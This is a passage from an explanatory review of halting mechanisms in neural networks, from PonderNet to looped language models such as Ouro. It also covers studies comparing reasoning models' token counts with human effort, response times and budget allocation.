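| Stop with probability 0.5 at each step | 2 | 0.64 |
| Stop with probability 0.2 at each step | 5 | 0 |
| Always stop after step 5 | 5 | 3.61 |
| Stop with probability 0.1 at each step | 10 | 0.53 |

Stopping sooner than the default incurs a penalty, just as stopping later does. Two policies that both average five steps can also have very different penalties. A little algebra explains the pattern. For a default with stopping chance g, the divergence equals

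average steps × log₂[1/(1 − g)] − entropy of p + a constant,

where entropy measures how unpredictable the stopping time is. The term therefore contains a price per step, 0.32 bits when g is 0.2, together with a reward for unpredictability. Banino and colleagues wanted that reward because it makes the network try out different numbers of steps during training.

In the information account of human effort, the cost of effort also grows with divergence from a default, which is the person's habitual responses. Following the default adds no cost in either case. But a habit concerns which response to give, while PonderNet's prior concerns only when to stop, so a network can reach a very surprising answer without penalty if it stops on the schedule the prior sets. Practice can also change a habit, but the designer fixes the prior. The two differ most over giving up early, because a person who falls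 back on habit avoids the cost, but a PonderNet network that always stops immediately has one of the larger penalties in the table. Like τ, the penalty applies only during training.

Banino and colleagues found that PonderNet was more accurate than ACT on parity and used less computation. ACT solved the task at only a few values of τ, and its results varied widely between runs. PonderNet failed only when the prior averaged about one step. With a prior of ten steps it settled at about three, so with β at 0.01 the prior influenced the number of steps but did not determine it. They also trained networks on inputs with up to 48 non-zero numbers and tested them on inputs with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfect and increased its steps to about five, while ACT did no better than chance.

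The other main test was bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks about short stories. PonderNet solved all 20 with an average error of 0.15%, and an earlier network with the same architecture, which used ACT, solved them all with an error of 0.29%. The spread between runs was larger than that difference, so the accuracy was about the same. But PonderNet used far less computation, taking 1,658 steps compared with 10,161 for the earlier network.

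### Looped language models

ACT and PonderNet are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers have reused their halting units in looped language models, which pass each token through the same layers several times. The best-known are the Ouro models, which Zhu, Wang and colleagues trained in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025). They have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, run up to four loops, and match ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks.

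Ouro's exit gate uses PonderNet's stopping probabilities and scores the output of every loop, but its default is uniform, with an exit equally likely at each of the four loops. The penalty per step therefore drops out of the formula above, leaving only the reward for unpredictability. Zhu and colleagues chose a uniform default so that exits would depend on the difficulty of the input and not on a general preference for less computation.

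They still needed the reward because of a feedback loop. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) explains that such gates both choose the exit and determine how much each loop's error counts in training. Later loops usually predict better, so the gate gives them more weight. They then get more training and improve further, until the model always runs every loop.

A second stage of training comes closer to the value of computation. With the rest of the model frozen, Zhu and colleagues measured how much each additional loop reduced the prediction error. They trained the gate towards a target probability of continuing,

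σ(50 × (improvement − 0.005)),

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 99%. The 0.005 looks like a price for a loop, set by the designers and applied one loop ahead, as in the myopic rule. It is a soft one, though. A loop that brings no improvement at all still has a 44% target for continuing.

At inference, Ouro exits at the first loop where the cumulative stopping probability reaches a threshold, q. With gate values of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 in the first three loops, the cumulative probability is 0.2, 0.44 and 0.78, so the model exits after two loops if q is 0.4, after three if it is 0.7 and after all four if it is 0.9. An operator can change q without retraining, but not τ. But q is only a cut-off on a probability, and the model doesn't compare it with any benefit.

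On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gate scored about 66% with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with about 67% for always running four. Without the second stage, it scored about 64%. An untrained rule that stops when the model's internal state has almost stopped changing scored within one or two points of the fully trained gate.

### Do early exits save computation?

Those results count only the loops up to the exit. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (Pagadala, 2026) points out that Ouro's released code always runs all four loops and then chooses which one to read the answer from, so exiting early saves no computation.

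One obstacle to early exit is that a language model uses stored records of earlier tokens, and Ouro keeps a separate set for each loop. If a token exits after two loops, later tokens have no record of it to use in their third. In *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026) let later tokens use the record from the exited token's last loop instead. This worked on Ouro without retraining and cut computation by up to 30% with no loss of performance.

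It is less clear how much of that saving depends on adapting to the input. Across six benchmarks, the larger Ouro reasoning model scored an average of 62.3% when it could exit early, using an average of 2.83 loops per generated token. It scored 62.1% when it always ran all four loops and 61.8% when it always ran three. Adaptive exits made more difference when the model ran fewer loops. It scored 58.4% with an average of 2.24 loops, compared with 48.9% when it always ran two.

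Mishra and colleagues also found that most tokens exited at the same loop as the token before, usually the second or third. They attribute this to the training term, which pulls every token towards the same default whether it is hard or easy. In small models with 160 million parameters, they applied the term only to the average over all tokens. Individual tokens could then depart from the default if others balanced them out, and commas and spaces exited early.

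Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) judge Ouro's gate more favorably in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*. At a very low threshold, the last loop that the gate accepted greatly improved the prediction, while the next one added almost nothing. The gate can apparently distinguish hard tokens from easy ones, even if the difference rarely affects when it halts at ordinary thresholds.

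Wu and colleagues also trained their own models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters and a maximum of eight loops. In one design the model predicted from an average of its states, much as in ACT. The halting units predicted an average of fewer than four loops per token, but when tokens had to reach a cumulative halting probability of 90% before stopping, they ran for 7.6 to 7.9 loops. One example token had an average of 3.7 loops but an 18% probability of halting at the last one, so its cumulative probability was only 82% before then. Graves's footnote described the same gap between expected time and actual computation, but here it arose without an elaborate trick.

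Scoring each loop separately fixed the problem only when Wu and colleagues also used a strong pull towards a default of about three loops. With a weak pull, tokens still ran more than six of the eight loops. With a pull ten times stronger, they ran about three, and the model predicted text slightly better than one that had no halting unit and ran the same number of loops. A further tenfold increase made every token run practically the same number of loops. Because the default favours early stops, the pull acts as a ponder cost, and here it improved the model within a narrow range of strengths.

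Most of the gain disappeared when the models generated 32 texts together, as servers do. The whole batch keeps looping until its last token exits, so it ran 4.4 to 4.7 loops instead of about three. Better scheduling may recover some of the gain. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) presents a scheduler for tokens that exit at different loops. On school mathematics problems, adaptive exits were more accurate than a fixed number of loops at every average depth, both for Ouro's gate and for a model that stops when its predictions converge.

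The stopping rule may not need to be learned. Pagadala trained a separate probe to predict when Ouro's answer would stop changing. Under a strict way of choosing thresholds, the probe saved 5.3 percentage points more of the four-loop budget than Ouro's gate, but it had no demonstrated advantage over stopping when two successive loops give nearly the same answer. Under a looser way of choosing thresholds, it saved 2.2 points less than the gate.

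### What happened to the step penalty?

Wu and colleagues also tested ACT's original ponder cost in models of 140 million parameters. They measured prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. With a 90% threshold, the results were:

| τ | Loops run, out of 8 | Prediction error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 7.99 | 1.203 |
| 0.003 | 7.95–7.98 | 1.203 |
| 0.01 | 7.18 | 1.205 |
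| 0.03 | 6.79 | 1.208 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.253 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.255 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.253 |

As the ponder cost rose from 0.03 to 0.1, the models went from almost seven loops to one, whereas tripling the cost of a step in the first section's halving example would remove only one or two steps. The drop was probably this large partly because extra loops helped these models so little. A model trained to run exactly three loops was only about 0.02 bits per byte worse than one trained to run eight, and with gains that small, a small change in the penalty can change the best stopping point a lot. Only two of the seven penalties made the number of loops vary noticeably between tokens, and at both of them a model without a halting unit matched ACT once ACT had saved about 1.5 loops. Each of the four largest penalties was tested in only one training run, but the drop is too big to be due to chance.

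Adding a penalty to a finished model seems to work no better. *RecurTrace* (2026) trained halting units on top of a frozen model, using ACT's penalty for one and PonderNet's for the other, and both stopped after a single loop. Few inputs benefited from more loops, so the pressure to stop early dominated. The paper notes that this doesn't refute either method when used as designed, with the whole network trained together.

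*AdaPonderLM* (2026) is one of the few recent language models that still train with a ponder penalty. It cuts computation from 4 to about 3.8 times that of an ordinary model, or roughly 5%, with little effect on the quality of its predictions. According to Mishra and colleagues, this saving is only theoretical, because the code still performs the computation counted as saved.

Others have dropped the penalty. *LT2* (2026) uses a fixed number of loops in training because ACT was unstable, sensitive to the penalty's weight and slow to run on many inputs at once. *Closing the Loop* (2026) uses Ouro's gate and the gate's reward for unpredictability.

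In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers*, Frey, Shomali and colleagues (2026) included a ponder penalty in their design but set it to zero. Each of the 12 layers in their models could repeat up to three, five or seven times. Looping improved the prediction of mathematical text by 22% over a model of similar size without loops. Graves had expected an unpenalised network to compute for as long as possible, but here the early layers repeated only a few times and only the later ones learned to repeat more. These are expected numbers of repeats, so they don't establish that the models saved any computation. They do show that a network can learn to use little computation in some layers without a penalty, because more wouldn't help.

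### Small recursive networks

Another group of recent systems uses much smaller networks to solve puzzles such as difficult Sudokus. The network in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) improves its answer over several rounds. After each round, it estimates the value of halting and of continuing using Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that predicts the future reward from each action. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026), which adopts the same method, explains that the target for halting is 1 if the current answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. This target deducts nothing for the rounds already used, so the network learns the benefit of stopping now. A maximum number of rounds keeps the computation finite.

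*Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2026) describes how training also sometimes imposes a random minimum number of rounds, so that the network is trained on continuing. On Sudoku, the original network did about as well as a version with a fixed number of rounds, but used substantially fewer rounds on average.

*Less is More* (2025) replaced this design with the Tiny Recursive Model, a simpler one with a single two-layer network. According to *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026), halting is used only to speed up training, by replacing each puzzle the network has finished with a new one. The trained model runs every round on each puzzle, regardless of the halting estimate, because a later round might correct a mistake.

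The estimate can be useful even when the aim isn't to save computation. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes work by Dillon in which several networks attempted the same Sudoku and the first to halt supplied the answer. This method solved 97% of a set of very hard puzzles. Stopping early was a sign that the answer was probably right, which is information about the benefit of more computation, not its cost.

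## Does the length of a model's reasoning match human effort?

A reasoning model stops thinking when it writes a token that marks the end of its reasoning, so it doesn't need a halting unit. The number of tokens it writes before then varies from problem to problem, and researchers have compared this number with how long people take. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave people and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 problems from seven tasks. Two were arithmetic, one in numerals and one in words. The others were syllogisms, judgements of logical consistency, relational reasoning, intuitive judgements about causes, and the ARC challenge, where the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers timed people to the millisecond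 but counted tokens for the model, because a model's speed depends mostly on its hardware.

Within each task, the number of reasoning tokens correlated with human response times at 0.57 on average. When the averages for the seven tasks were compared, the correlation was 0.97. Five other models gave similar results.

### What the correlations measure

The within-task correlation compares problems of the same kind, so it shows, for example, whether the model writes more on syllogisms that take people longer. A correlation of 0.57 means one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. The correlation was well below the average for some tasks, at 0.43 for syllogisms and 0.27 for relational reasoning.

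The cross-task correlation is higher, at 0.97, but it comes from only seven points, and the usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to almost 1. The tasks also differ in many ways. Arithmetic took people the least time and models the least reasoning, while ARC took the most of both. Anything else that is small for a sum and large for a grid puzzle would also correlate with response time.

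Both correlations would stay the same if a model wrote ten times as much on every problem. They therefore measure how a model divides its computation between problems, but not how much it computes overall. A penalty on each step would most directly affect the overall amount.

Reading time complicates the within-task comparison, because people take longer to read longer problems. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, controlled for text length in an experiment with 120 people and 160 problems. Each problem gave the beginning and end of a short story, and people chose the better of two explanations for what happened in between. Text length alone correlated with response time at 0.67. After Arthur controlled for length, the token counts of seven reasoning models still correlated with response time at 0.23 to 0.55. The best model's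 token counts explained 30% of the remaining variation.

Those figures come from one run per problem. When Arthur averaged 25 runs of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, at a setting that made its word choice more random, its correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Studies that use a single run probably understate the match.

### Why response time isn't effort cost

More effort doesn't always mean more time. People gave up more money to avoid harder levels of the N-back task, even though those levels took no longer, and in the Stroop task a quick answer can take more effort than a slow one. People may also answer quickly because they have given up. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* describes a simulation in which correct answers to complex problems came sooner on average than correct answers to simpler ones, because more of them were lucky guesses.

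Token counts might similarly miss the extra effort of keeping more in mind, as the 3-back requires. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Thinking*, studied problems in which a model has to track a system as it moves from state to state. The length of reasoning that worked best increased with the number of moves, but not with the number of possible states.

Existing studies compare token counts with the time people take, not with effort cost. To test whether token counts track effort cost, researchers could offer people money to swap an easier problem for a harder one, as in effort discounting, and compare the amounts they accept with the token counts.

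### Three objections

The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published three critical letters in 2026 and a reply to each. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) summarises the exchange, and Hu wrote one of the letters.

In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied how much the model GPT-OSS-120B reasoned by setting its effort to low, medium or high. In one condition, they removed the reasoning altogether. Accuracy hardly changed in five of six tasks. In a sample of 12 sums, the model wrote about as much for two-digit numbers as for one-digit numbers, whereas people took longer over the two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models reproduce a pattern in their training data, where harder problems come with longer worked solutions.

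The accuracy result is weak evidence against a match between reasoning length and human effort. Most adults will get 47 + 38 right whether they have ten seconds or a minute, but they still take longer on it than on 7 + 5. The result matters more to whether models treat reasoning as costly. If a model does just as well without its reasoning, those tokens had almost no benefit, and an agent that weighed their benefit against a cost wouldn't have written them.

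More reasoning helps with harder problems. Arthur found that moving GPT-OSS-20B from low to high effort raised its accuracy from 53.8% to 69.2% on the third of problems that people found hardest, but didn't help on the easiest third. According to *Exstill* (2026), raising the effort setting of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, but used about 2.5 times as many tokens.

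De Varda and colleagues replied that reasoning length is linked to accuracy and varies with several aspects of a problem's complexity. In arithmetic, these include the operation, the number of digits, the number of terms and whether the sum requires carrying. Even 2 + 2 produces some text, but they argue that this minimum is low and that the amount grows with difficulty. Hu and Wang tested these four aspects on two GPT-OSS models, with sums written in numerals and in words. They made the same 16 comparisons at three effort settings, and the harder version received more tokens in 47 of the 48. These are not 48 independent tests, because the effort setting barely changed the token counts for arithmetic. But the harder version received more tokens in at least 15 of the 16 comparisons at each setting, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Vankov and colleagues' 12 sums were probably too few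 to reveal a small difference.

Hu's letter raised a different doubt, that the text a model writes may help it produce later text without representing the computation behind the answer. De Varda and colleagues replied that the length of a model's reasoning could predict human response times even if its content were unreliable. They also pointed out that when people describe their thinking aloud, their descriptions are not a transparent record either.

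That reply is right about prediction, but Hu's doubt still matters if tokens are supposed to measure the computation a problem requires. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* describes models that continue reasoning after their final answer can be read from their internal activity. Stopping them early saved up to 68% of tokens with little loss of accuracy. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a 2025 study in which 30% to 60% of reasoning steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. A token count therefore includes an unknown amount of text that did little to produce the answer. The count may still correlate well with difficulty if models write more surplus text on harder problems.

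Dujmović objected to inferring a shared mechanism from similar behaviour, and compared people and models to a bird and a car. Both take longer over a longer journey, but knowing how a bird flies tells us little about how a car's engine works. Bowers, one of Vankov's co-authors, has argued much the same about vision. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) presents his case that a network may recognise objects as well as people do, but in a different way.

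De Varda and colleagues accepted the distinction and defended the match as a finding at the rational level. A rational-level explanation describes what a problem requires of any efficient solver, while an algorithmic-level explanation describes the steps the solver actually takes. Limiting the claim to the rational level makes it easier to defend but less informative about cost. If the match comes from what the problems require, two solvers could share it even if only one of them found thinking costly.

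### Is the effort setting a ceiling?

Hu and Wang tested whether the match depends on how much a model reasons. They ran GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at all three effort settings on six of the seven tasks, leaving out ARC. The match was about equally close at each setting. Averaged over models and tasks, the within-task correlations were 0.570, 0.567 and 0.562 at low, medium and high effort, on a transformed scale used for comparing correlations. The cross-task correlation was about 0.89 at every setting.

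Those figures make the statistical evidence for no effect look stronger than it is. Hu and Wang calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The factors for the three pairs of settings were 0.41 to 0.43, so the data were about 2.4 times as likely if the setting made no difference as if it did. Someone who started with even odds would end up about 70% confident that the setting made no difference. By the usual convention, the ratio must be at least three to count as moderate evidence.

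A more basic problem, which Hu and Wang point out, is that we learn nothing from a stable correlation if the setting doesn't change how much the models write. Average length was practically the same at low and high effort on both arithmetic tasks, so four of the twelve combinations of model and task are uninformative. Length changed more on the logical-consistency and relational tasks, but only slightly compared with the differences between tasks.

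They conclude that the setting is an upper limit on tokens, and that training has already fixed how the model divides its tokens between problems. One of their findings fits this reading. An upper limit affects only reasoning that would otherwise exceed it, so it should not change short reasoning about sums and should have more effect on longer tasks.

A ceiling should also leave other signs. Suppose three problems take people 5, 10 and 20 seconds, and a model with no restriction writes 100, 400 and 1,600 tokens:

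| | 5-second problem | 10-second problem | 20-second problem | Correlation (logarithms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No restriction | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 1.00 |
| Every length halved | 50 | 200 | 800 | 1.00 |
| Ceiling of 500 tokens | 100 | 400 | 500 | 0.92 |

A ceiling on reasoning length lowers the correlation, because all problems that would exceed it get the same number of tokens. An effort setting that scales every length equally leaves the correlation unchanged. Hu and Wang's stable correlations therefore fit a weak effort setting at least as well as a ceiling that cuts reasoning short. They report average lengths, which can't show whether lengths bunch at a maximum. A histogram of lengths at low effort would be a much better test.

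Vankov and colleagues say the model learned in training to reason for longer or shorter depending on the effort setting, so the setting doesn't sound like a cut-off. It has large effects in other models. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* estimates that, in one decision task, GPT-5's reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), moving GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort on a science exam raised reasoning's share of the total cost from 76.7% to 85.5%. If the other costs stayed the same, the model did almost twice as much reasoning. Raising a cut-off would also increase these averages, so they don't show how the setting works.

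Hu and Wang's results don't establish that training fixes the allocation, although this is plausible and resembles the agent in the first section that has learned to stop after three steps. A model that estimated each problem's difficulty while reasoning, and used the setting only to scale that estimate up or down, would produce the same stable correlations.

### Copying the reasoning loses some of the match

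Vankov and colleagues suggest that models reproduce a pattern in worked solutions. If so, a model trained directly on worked solutions should learn the pattern well. Supervised distillation trains a student model this way, by having it imitate the reasoning that a stronger teacher model has written. The teacher was instead trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for correct answers.

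Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared 14 models in *Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* The length of the teacher models' reasoning had a correlation of 0.64 with the human measure of difficulty, which accounts for about 41% of the variation. For the students distilled from them, the correlation was 0.34, which accounts for about 12%. The students also matched people less well than they had before distillation.

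The paper attributes this to students lengthening their reasoning by a constant factor of about 2.44, regardless of difficulty. That can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying every length by the same number doesn't change a correlation. The students must also have become worse at giving the extra tokens to the right problems.

This is a problem for the idea that long demonstrations alone produce the match, but it is weaker support for the paper's own conclusion that human-like allocation emerges from reinforcement learning. Arthur also tested DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model from which DeepSeek-R1 was built. When told to think step by step, DeepSeek-V3 reached a correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Some of the match seems to exist before a model learns to reason by reinforcement, and imitation can damage it.

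### Invented words and joined questions

The match is much weaker for problems that don't have steps to work through. In *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026), Italian speakers judged the meanings of invented words. In one experiment they saw a real word, such as "alcolismo", and chose which of two invented words was closer to it in meaning. In the other, they saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. Each experiment had 60 participants and 50 items.

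Chen and colleagues gave the same items to DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, using two versions of the instructions. Of the eight correlations between reasoning tokens and response times, only one was statistically reliable (0.28, for o4-mini). Eight independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time. In the second experiment, o4-mini also used more reasoning tokens on items that people disagreed about. DeepSeek-R1 had no reliable correlation on either measure.

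A study with 50 items has only slightly better than an even chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, so a weak relationship could exist, but one as strong as 0.57 would almost certainly have appeared. The models also agreed with people's choices only slightly more often than chance, and in the first experiment even that difference wasn't reliable. They may have missed the cues in sound and spelling that make some items easy for people. If so, they weren't solving the same problem as people, and there was no shared difficulty for their token counts to reflect.

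Joined questions reveal another irregularity. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, took 250 pairs of mathematics questions from different subjects and gave each of ten models the two questions separately and then together. If the questions have nothing to do with each other, one might expect the tokens to add up. For each model they calculated

Σ |tokens for the pair − (tokens for the first + tokens for the second)| ÷ Σ (tokens for the first + tokens for the second),

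where the sums run over all the pairs. The result was between 32% and 53%. If two questions take 1,000 and 2,000 tokens separately, a gap of 40% means that the pair takes 1,200 tokens more or fewer than the expected 3,000.

The models do respond to difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues made questions harder by repeating an operation up to 30 times, average reasoning length almost always rose in nine of the ten models, all but the smallest distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. A model can rank problems well by difficulty and still use inconsistent amounts of reasoning on them, and a correlation mostly reflects the ranking.

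Zhang and colleagues measured the length of the models' reasoning. They didn't ask the models to predict how much work a compound task needs, so the result doesn't show that the models misjudged it. Some of the gap is also noise, since lengths vary between runs and each average came from eight runs. The researchers call such patterns abnormal by human standards, but they didn't test people on the pairs.

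An agent whose thinking has a cost would not necessarily spend as many steps on two problems together as it would on each alone, added up, either. The agent from the first section spends three steps on a problem worth 10 when each step costs 1 and halves the chance of failure. It spends six steps on two such problems with separate rewards. If it instead earns 20 only when both answers are right, a fourth step on each is worth taking, for a total of eight. A shared limit of fewer than six steps would make the total smaller than the sum.

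Training can make reasoning length more consistent. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four models on correct solutions in which the reasoning for the pair was nearly as long as the reasoning for its parts combined. In the smallest model, the gap between these lengths fell from 53% to 31%, and average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 47.6% to 52.4%. Training on randomly chosen correct solutions to the same questions raised accuracy only to 49.3%.

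### Difficulty without a price

Tokens and response times can rise together because harder problems take more work. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by the school method requires four single-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers requires sixteen. A program that followed this method would take the most steps on the problems that take people longest, even if it had no procedure for deciding whether to continue. DeepSeek-R1's training rewarded correct answers, not short ones, so the match between its token counts and people's response times may have arisen without any penalty for using tokens.

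A price can even produce the opposite pattern. Suppose two problems are each worth 10. On the easier one, every step removes half of the remaining chance of failure, and on the harder one every step removes a quarter. An agent that continues only while the next step is worth its price takes the following numbers of steps:

| Price of a step | Easier problem | Harder problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 6 | 12 |
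| 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

When steps are cheap, the agent thinks longer about the harder problem. When they are expensive, it soon gives up on that problem because each step achieves too little. Longer reasoning on harder problems is therefore compatible with a low price or none at all, and an early stop on problems that aren't worth solving would be better evidence of a cost. (Whether reasoning models persist with attempts that are failing is a separate question.)

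If these models always used their full allowance, or the same number of tokens on every problem, the length of their reasoning would not correlate with human response times. Since it does, something related to difficulty must affect when they stop. That could be an estimate of how much another step would help, a learned association between kinds of problem and lengths of answer, or just reaching the end of a procedure.

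Changing the effort setting can't show whether a cost is involved, because the setting is itself a request for more or less reasoning. A version of the reward test would be more informative. Researchers would tell a reasoning model what a correct answer was worth and what each token cost, then vary the two separately and record when the model stopped reasoning.

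## Do reasoning models spend thought where it pays?

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) came the closest so far to that reward test. They gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. They showed the model every question and its point value at the start, gave it one budget of reasoning tokens for the whole exam, and prompted it to maximise its total score. The model could answer in any order, skip questions or come back to them.

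The budget is a hard limit, so there is no stated penalty for each token used. But even if thinking carries no penalty at all, a model that divides its tokens well should favour valuable questions, as in the first section's example of two problems that share a limit.

Fan and colleagues gave questions random values from 1 to 15 points and correlated these with the tokens each question received. In exams where every question was worth the same, they did this for position and difficulty, correcting each for the other. The average correlations were:

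| Tokens correlated with | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

Even an ideal agent's amount of thinking might correlate only modestly with value, because in the halving example doubling the reward adds only one step. But when a model can't attempt every question, value should strongly affect which ones it attempts. In the 20-question exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions on average, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on 23%.

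To judge these choices, Fan and colleagues estimated each question's points per token from a separate run in which the model could use up to 40,960 tokens on that question alone. In one set of 10-question exams, the models' choices overlapped by 59% with the questions that had the most points per token, the same as random choices would have. They overlapped by 76% with the earliest questions. The models spent nearly a third of their tokens on questions that the same model had got wrong even with the larger budget.

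The models mostly worked through the questions in the order they appeared. This lowered their scores when the hardest questions came first and were worth the least. In that case, the two DeepSeek-V4 models scored on average 16 to 19 percentage points lower than when the easiest questions came first. But the models did adjust their order somewhat according to the questions' value. When the hardest questions came first and all questions were worth the same, the correlation between Qwen3-32B's solving order and the printed order was 0.26. It fell to −0.25 when the easy questions at the end were worth more, so the model tended to start nearer the end. The other four smaller models shifted in the same direction.

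One version of the prompt told the models that questions might need different amounts of reasoning and that they should plan. In the 20-question exams, this raised the share of questions that the smaller models worked on from 40% to 54%. However, these models favored high-value questions less than before, as the correlation between the tokens they spent on a question and its point value fell from 0.16 to 0.08.

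Fan and colleagues also divided the budget equally and ran each question separately. With 5 questions, the models scored 2.6 points higher on average when they allocated the budget themselves than with the equal split. With 20, they scored 5 points lower on average, and all seven models did worse. Some of that loss may come from handling all 20 questions in one text.

Fan and colleagues didn't give these exams to people, so their results show that the models allocate effort badly, but not that people would do better. People do respond to pay in simpler tasks, such as the Stroop experiment with paid colours, but plenty of students presumably also answer exam questions in order until time runs out.

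### Stronger models and other incentives

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models of mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, contests of six equally valuable problems. Each model's budget was 20% or 80% of what it used without a limit. Without tools, every model was less accurate on the last problem than on the first at both budgets, even though the problems were in random order.

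The best division of the budget, calculated from each model's results on single problems, beat the model's own division in 71 of 72 comparisons. The gap probably overstates how badly the models divide the budget, because the calculation uses hindsight and only five runs per budget level, so it favours problems on which the model got lucky. At the looser budget, an equal split also beat the models' own division for three or four of the six models without tools (the paper gives both figures). That comparison favours the equal split, because it counts a problem as solved if any recorded success fit within that problem's share of the budget.

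When the models could use tools, their most common failure depended on the budget. With the tight budget, most of them stopped too late on some problems and used up what they needed for others. With the looser budget, they more often stopped too early, giving up after partial progress on a problem they had solved when it was given alone.

Promises of money are a weaker test than exam points, because a model has no use for money. *Artificial Effort* (2026) found no significant effect of stated payments on accuracy, and argues that language models have no effort to adjust because each query triggers a fixed process. That is a fair description of how a model computes a single token, but a reasoning model can vary how many tokens it writes. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), promising money to the small model Mistral 7B reduced its average response from 452 tokens to 440, while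 threatening a loss raised it to 470, although an agent that wanted the money should have tried harder in both cases.

### What happens when an attempt is failing?

An agent that weighs the effort of thinking against its likely benefit should give up when success looks unlikely. Wang looked for signs of this in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026), using the data with which De Varda and colleagues had compared reasoning length and human response times. The main task was the ARC challenge, a set of visual puzzles with coloured grids, and the data included 4,091 human attempts at 400 problems. Wang compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem, because harder problems take longer and produce more failures.

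People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, whereas models' failed traces were about 26% longer than their successful ones. In a joint analysis of people and models, the ratio of successful to failed length was about half as large for models as for people (a difference of −0.66 log units, 95% confidence interval −0.81 to −0.50).

The separate analyses imply a smaller difference, about −0.47. The joint analysis gives each problem one difficulty level, estimated mostly from human attempts because there are more of them. If a puzzle is easy for people but hard for models, long failed traces on it will make models look more persistent than they are.

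This matters even more for the relational-reasoning task, where the joint analysis gave a difference of −0.97. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer than failed ones in both groups, by 0.42 log units for people and 0.31 for models. Each model also made only five to eight errors, so this task provides little evidence that models persist where people give up. The results for the intuitive-reasoning task are closer to those for the visual puzzle, with a joint difference of −0.41, although the effect in people was not statistically reliable.

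The data contain only one attempt per model on each problem, so Wang had to compare a model that failed on a problem with other models that solved it. That comparison can't show that any one model writes more when it is failing. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that used repeated attempts. It looked at problems from the 2025 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, that drew both right and wrong answers. On 72% of them, the longer response was more likely to be wrong.

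The human data don't identify the participants, so careful people may have taken longer and succeeded more often, without anybody giving up. People also had to build their answer by editing a grid. Adjusting for the number of edits halves the difference in time between their successful and failed attempts, so they may have spent some of the extra time drawing the answer. But the edits also suggest that some people gave up early. Among failed attempts, the quickest quarter had a median of 16 edits, compared with 79 for the slowest quarter.

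Long failures don't show that thinking has no cost for a model, either. Suppose an agent earns 12 points for a solution, loses 1 point per step and can tell when it has succeeded. There is an even chance that it can't solve the problem, and otherwise each step has an even chance of solving it. The first step has an expected reward of 3 points. After one, two and three failures, the expected reward of the next step is 2, 1.2 and 0.67, because each failure makes it likelier that the problem is unsolvable for the agent. The agent gives up after three failed steps, when another step would lose more than it is expected to earn. Its failures always take three steps, while its successes take 1.6 on average.

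This agent weighs a cost at every step, yet its failed attempts are still long. It would give up after four failed steps if a solution were worth 24, so the evidence that it weighs a cost is that its persistence changes with the reward. An agent that could tell immediately which problems it couldn't solve would give up on them quickly. People may therefore differ from models in how well they judge their chances of success, rather than in how costly thinking is for them.

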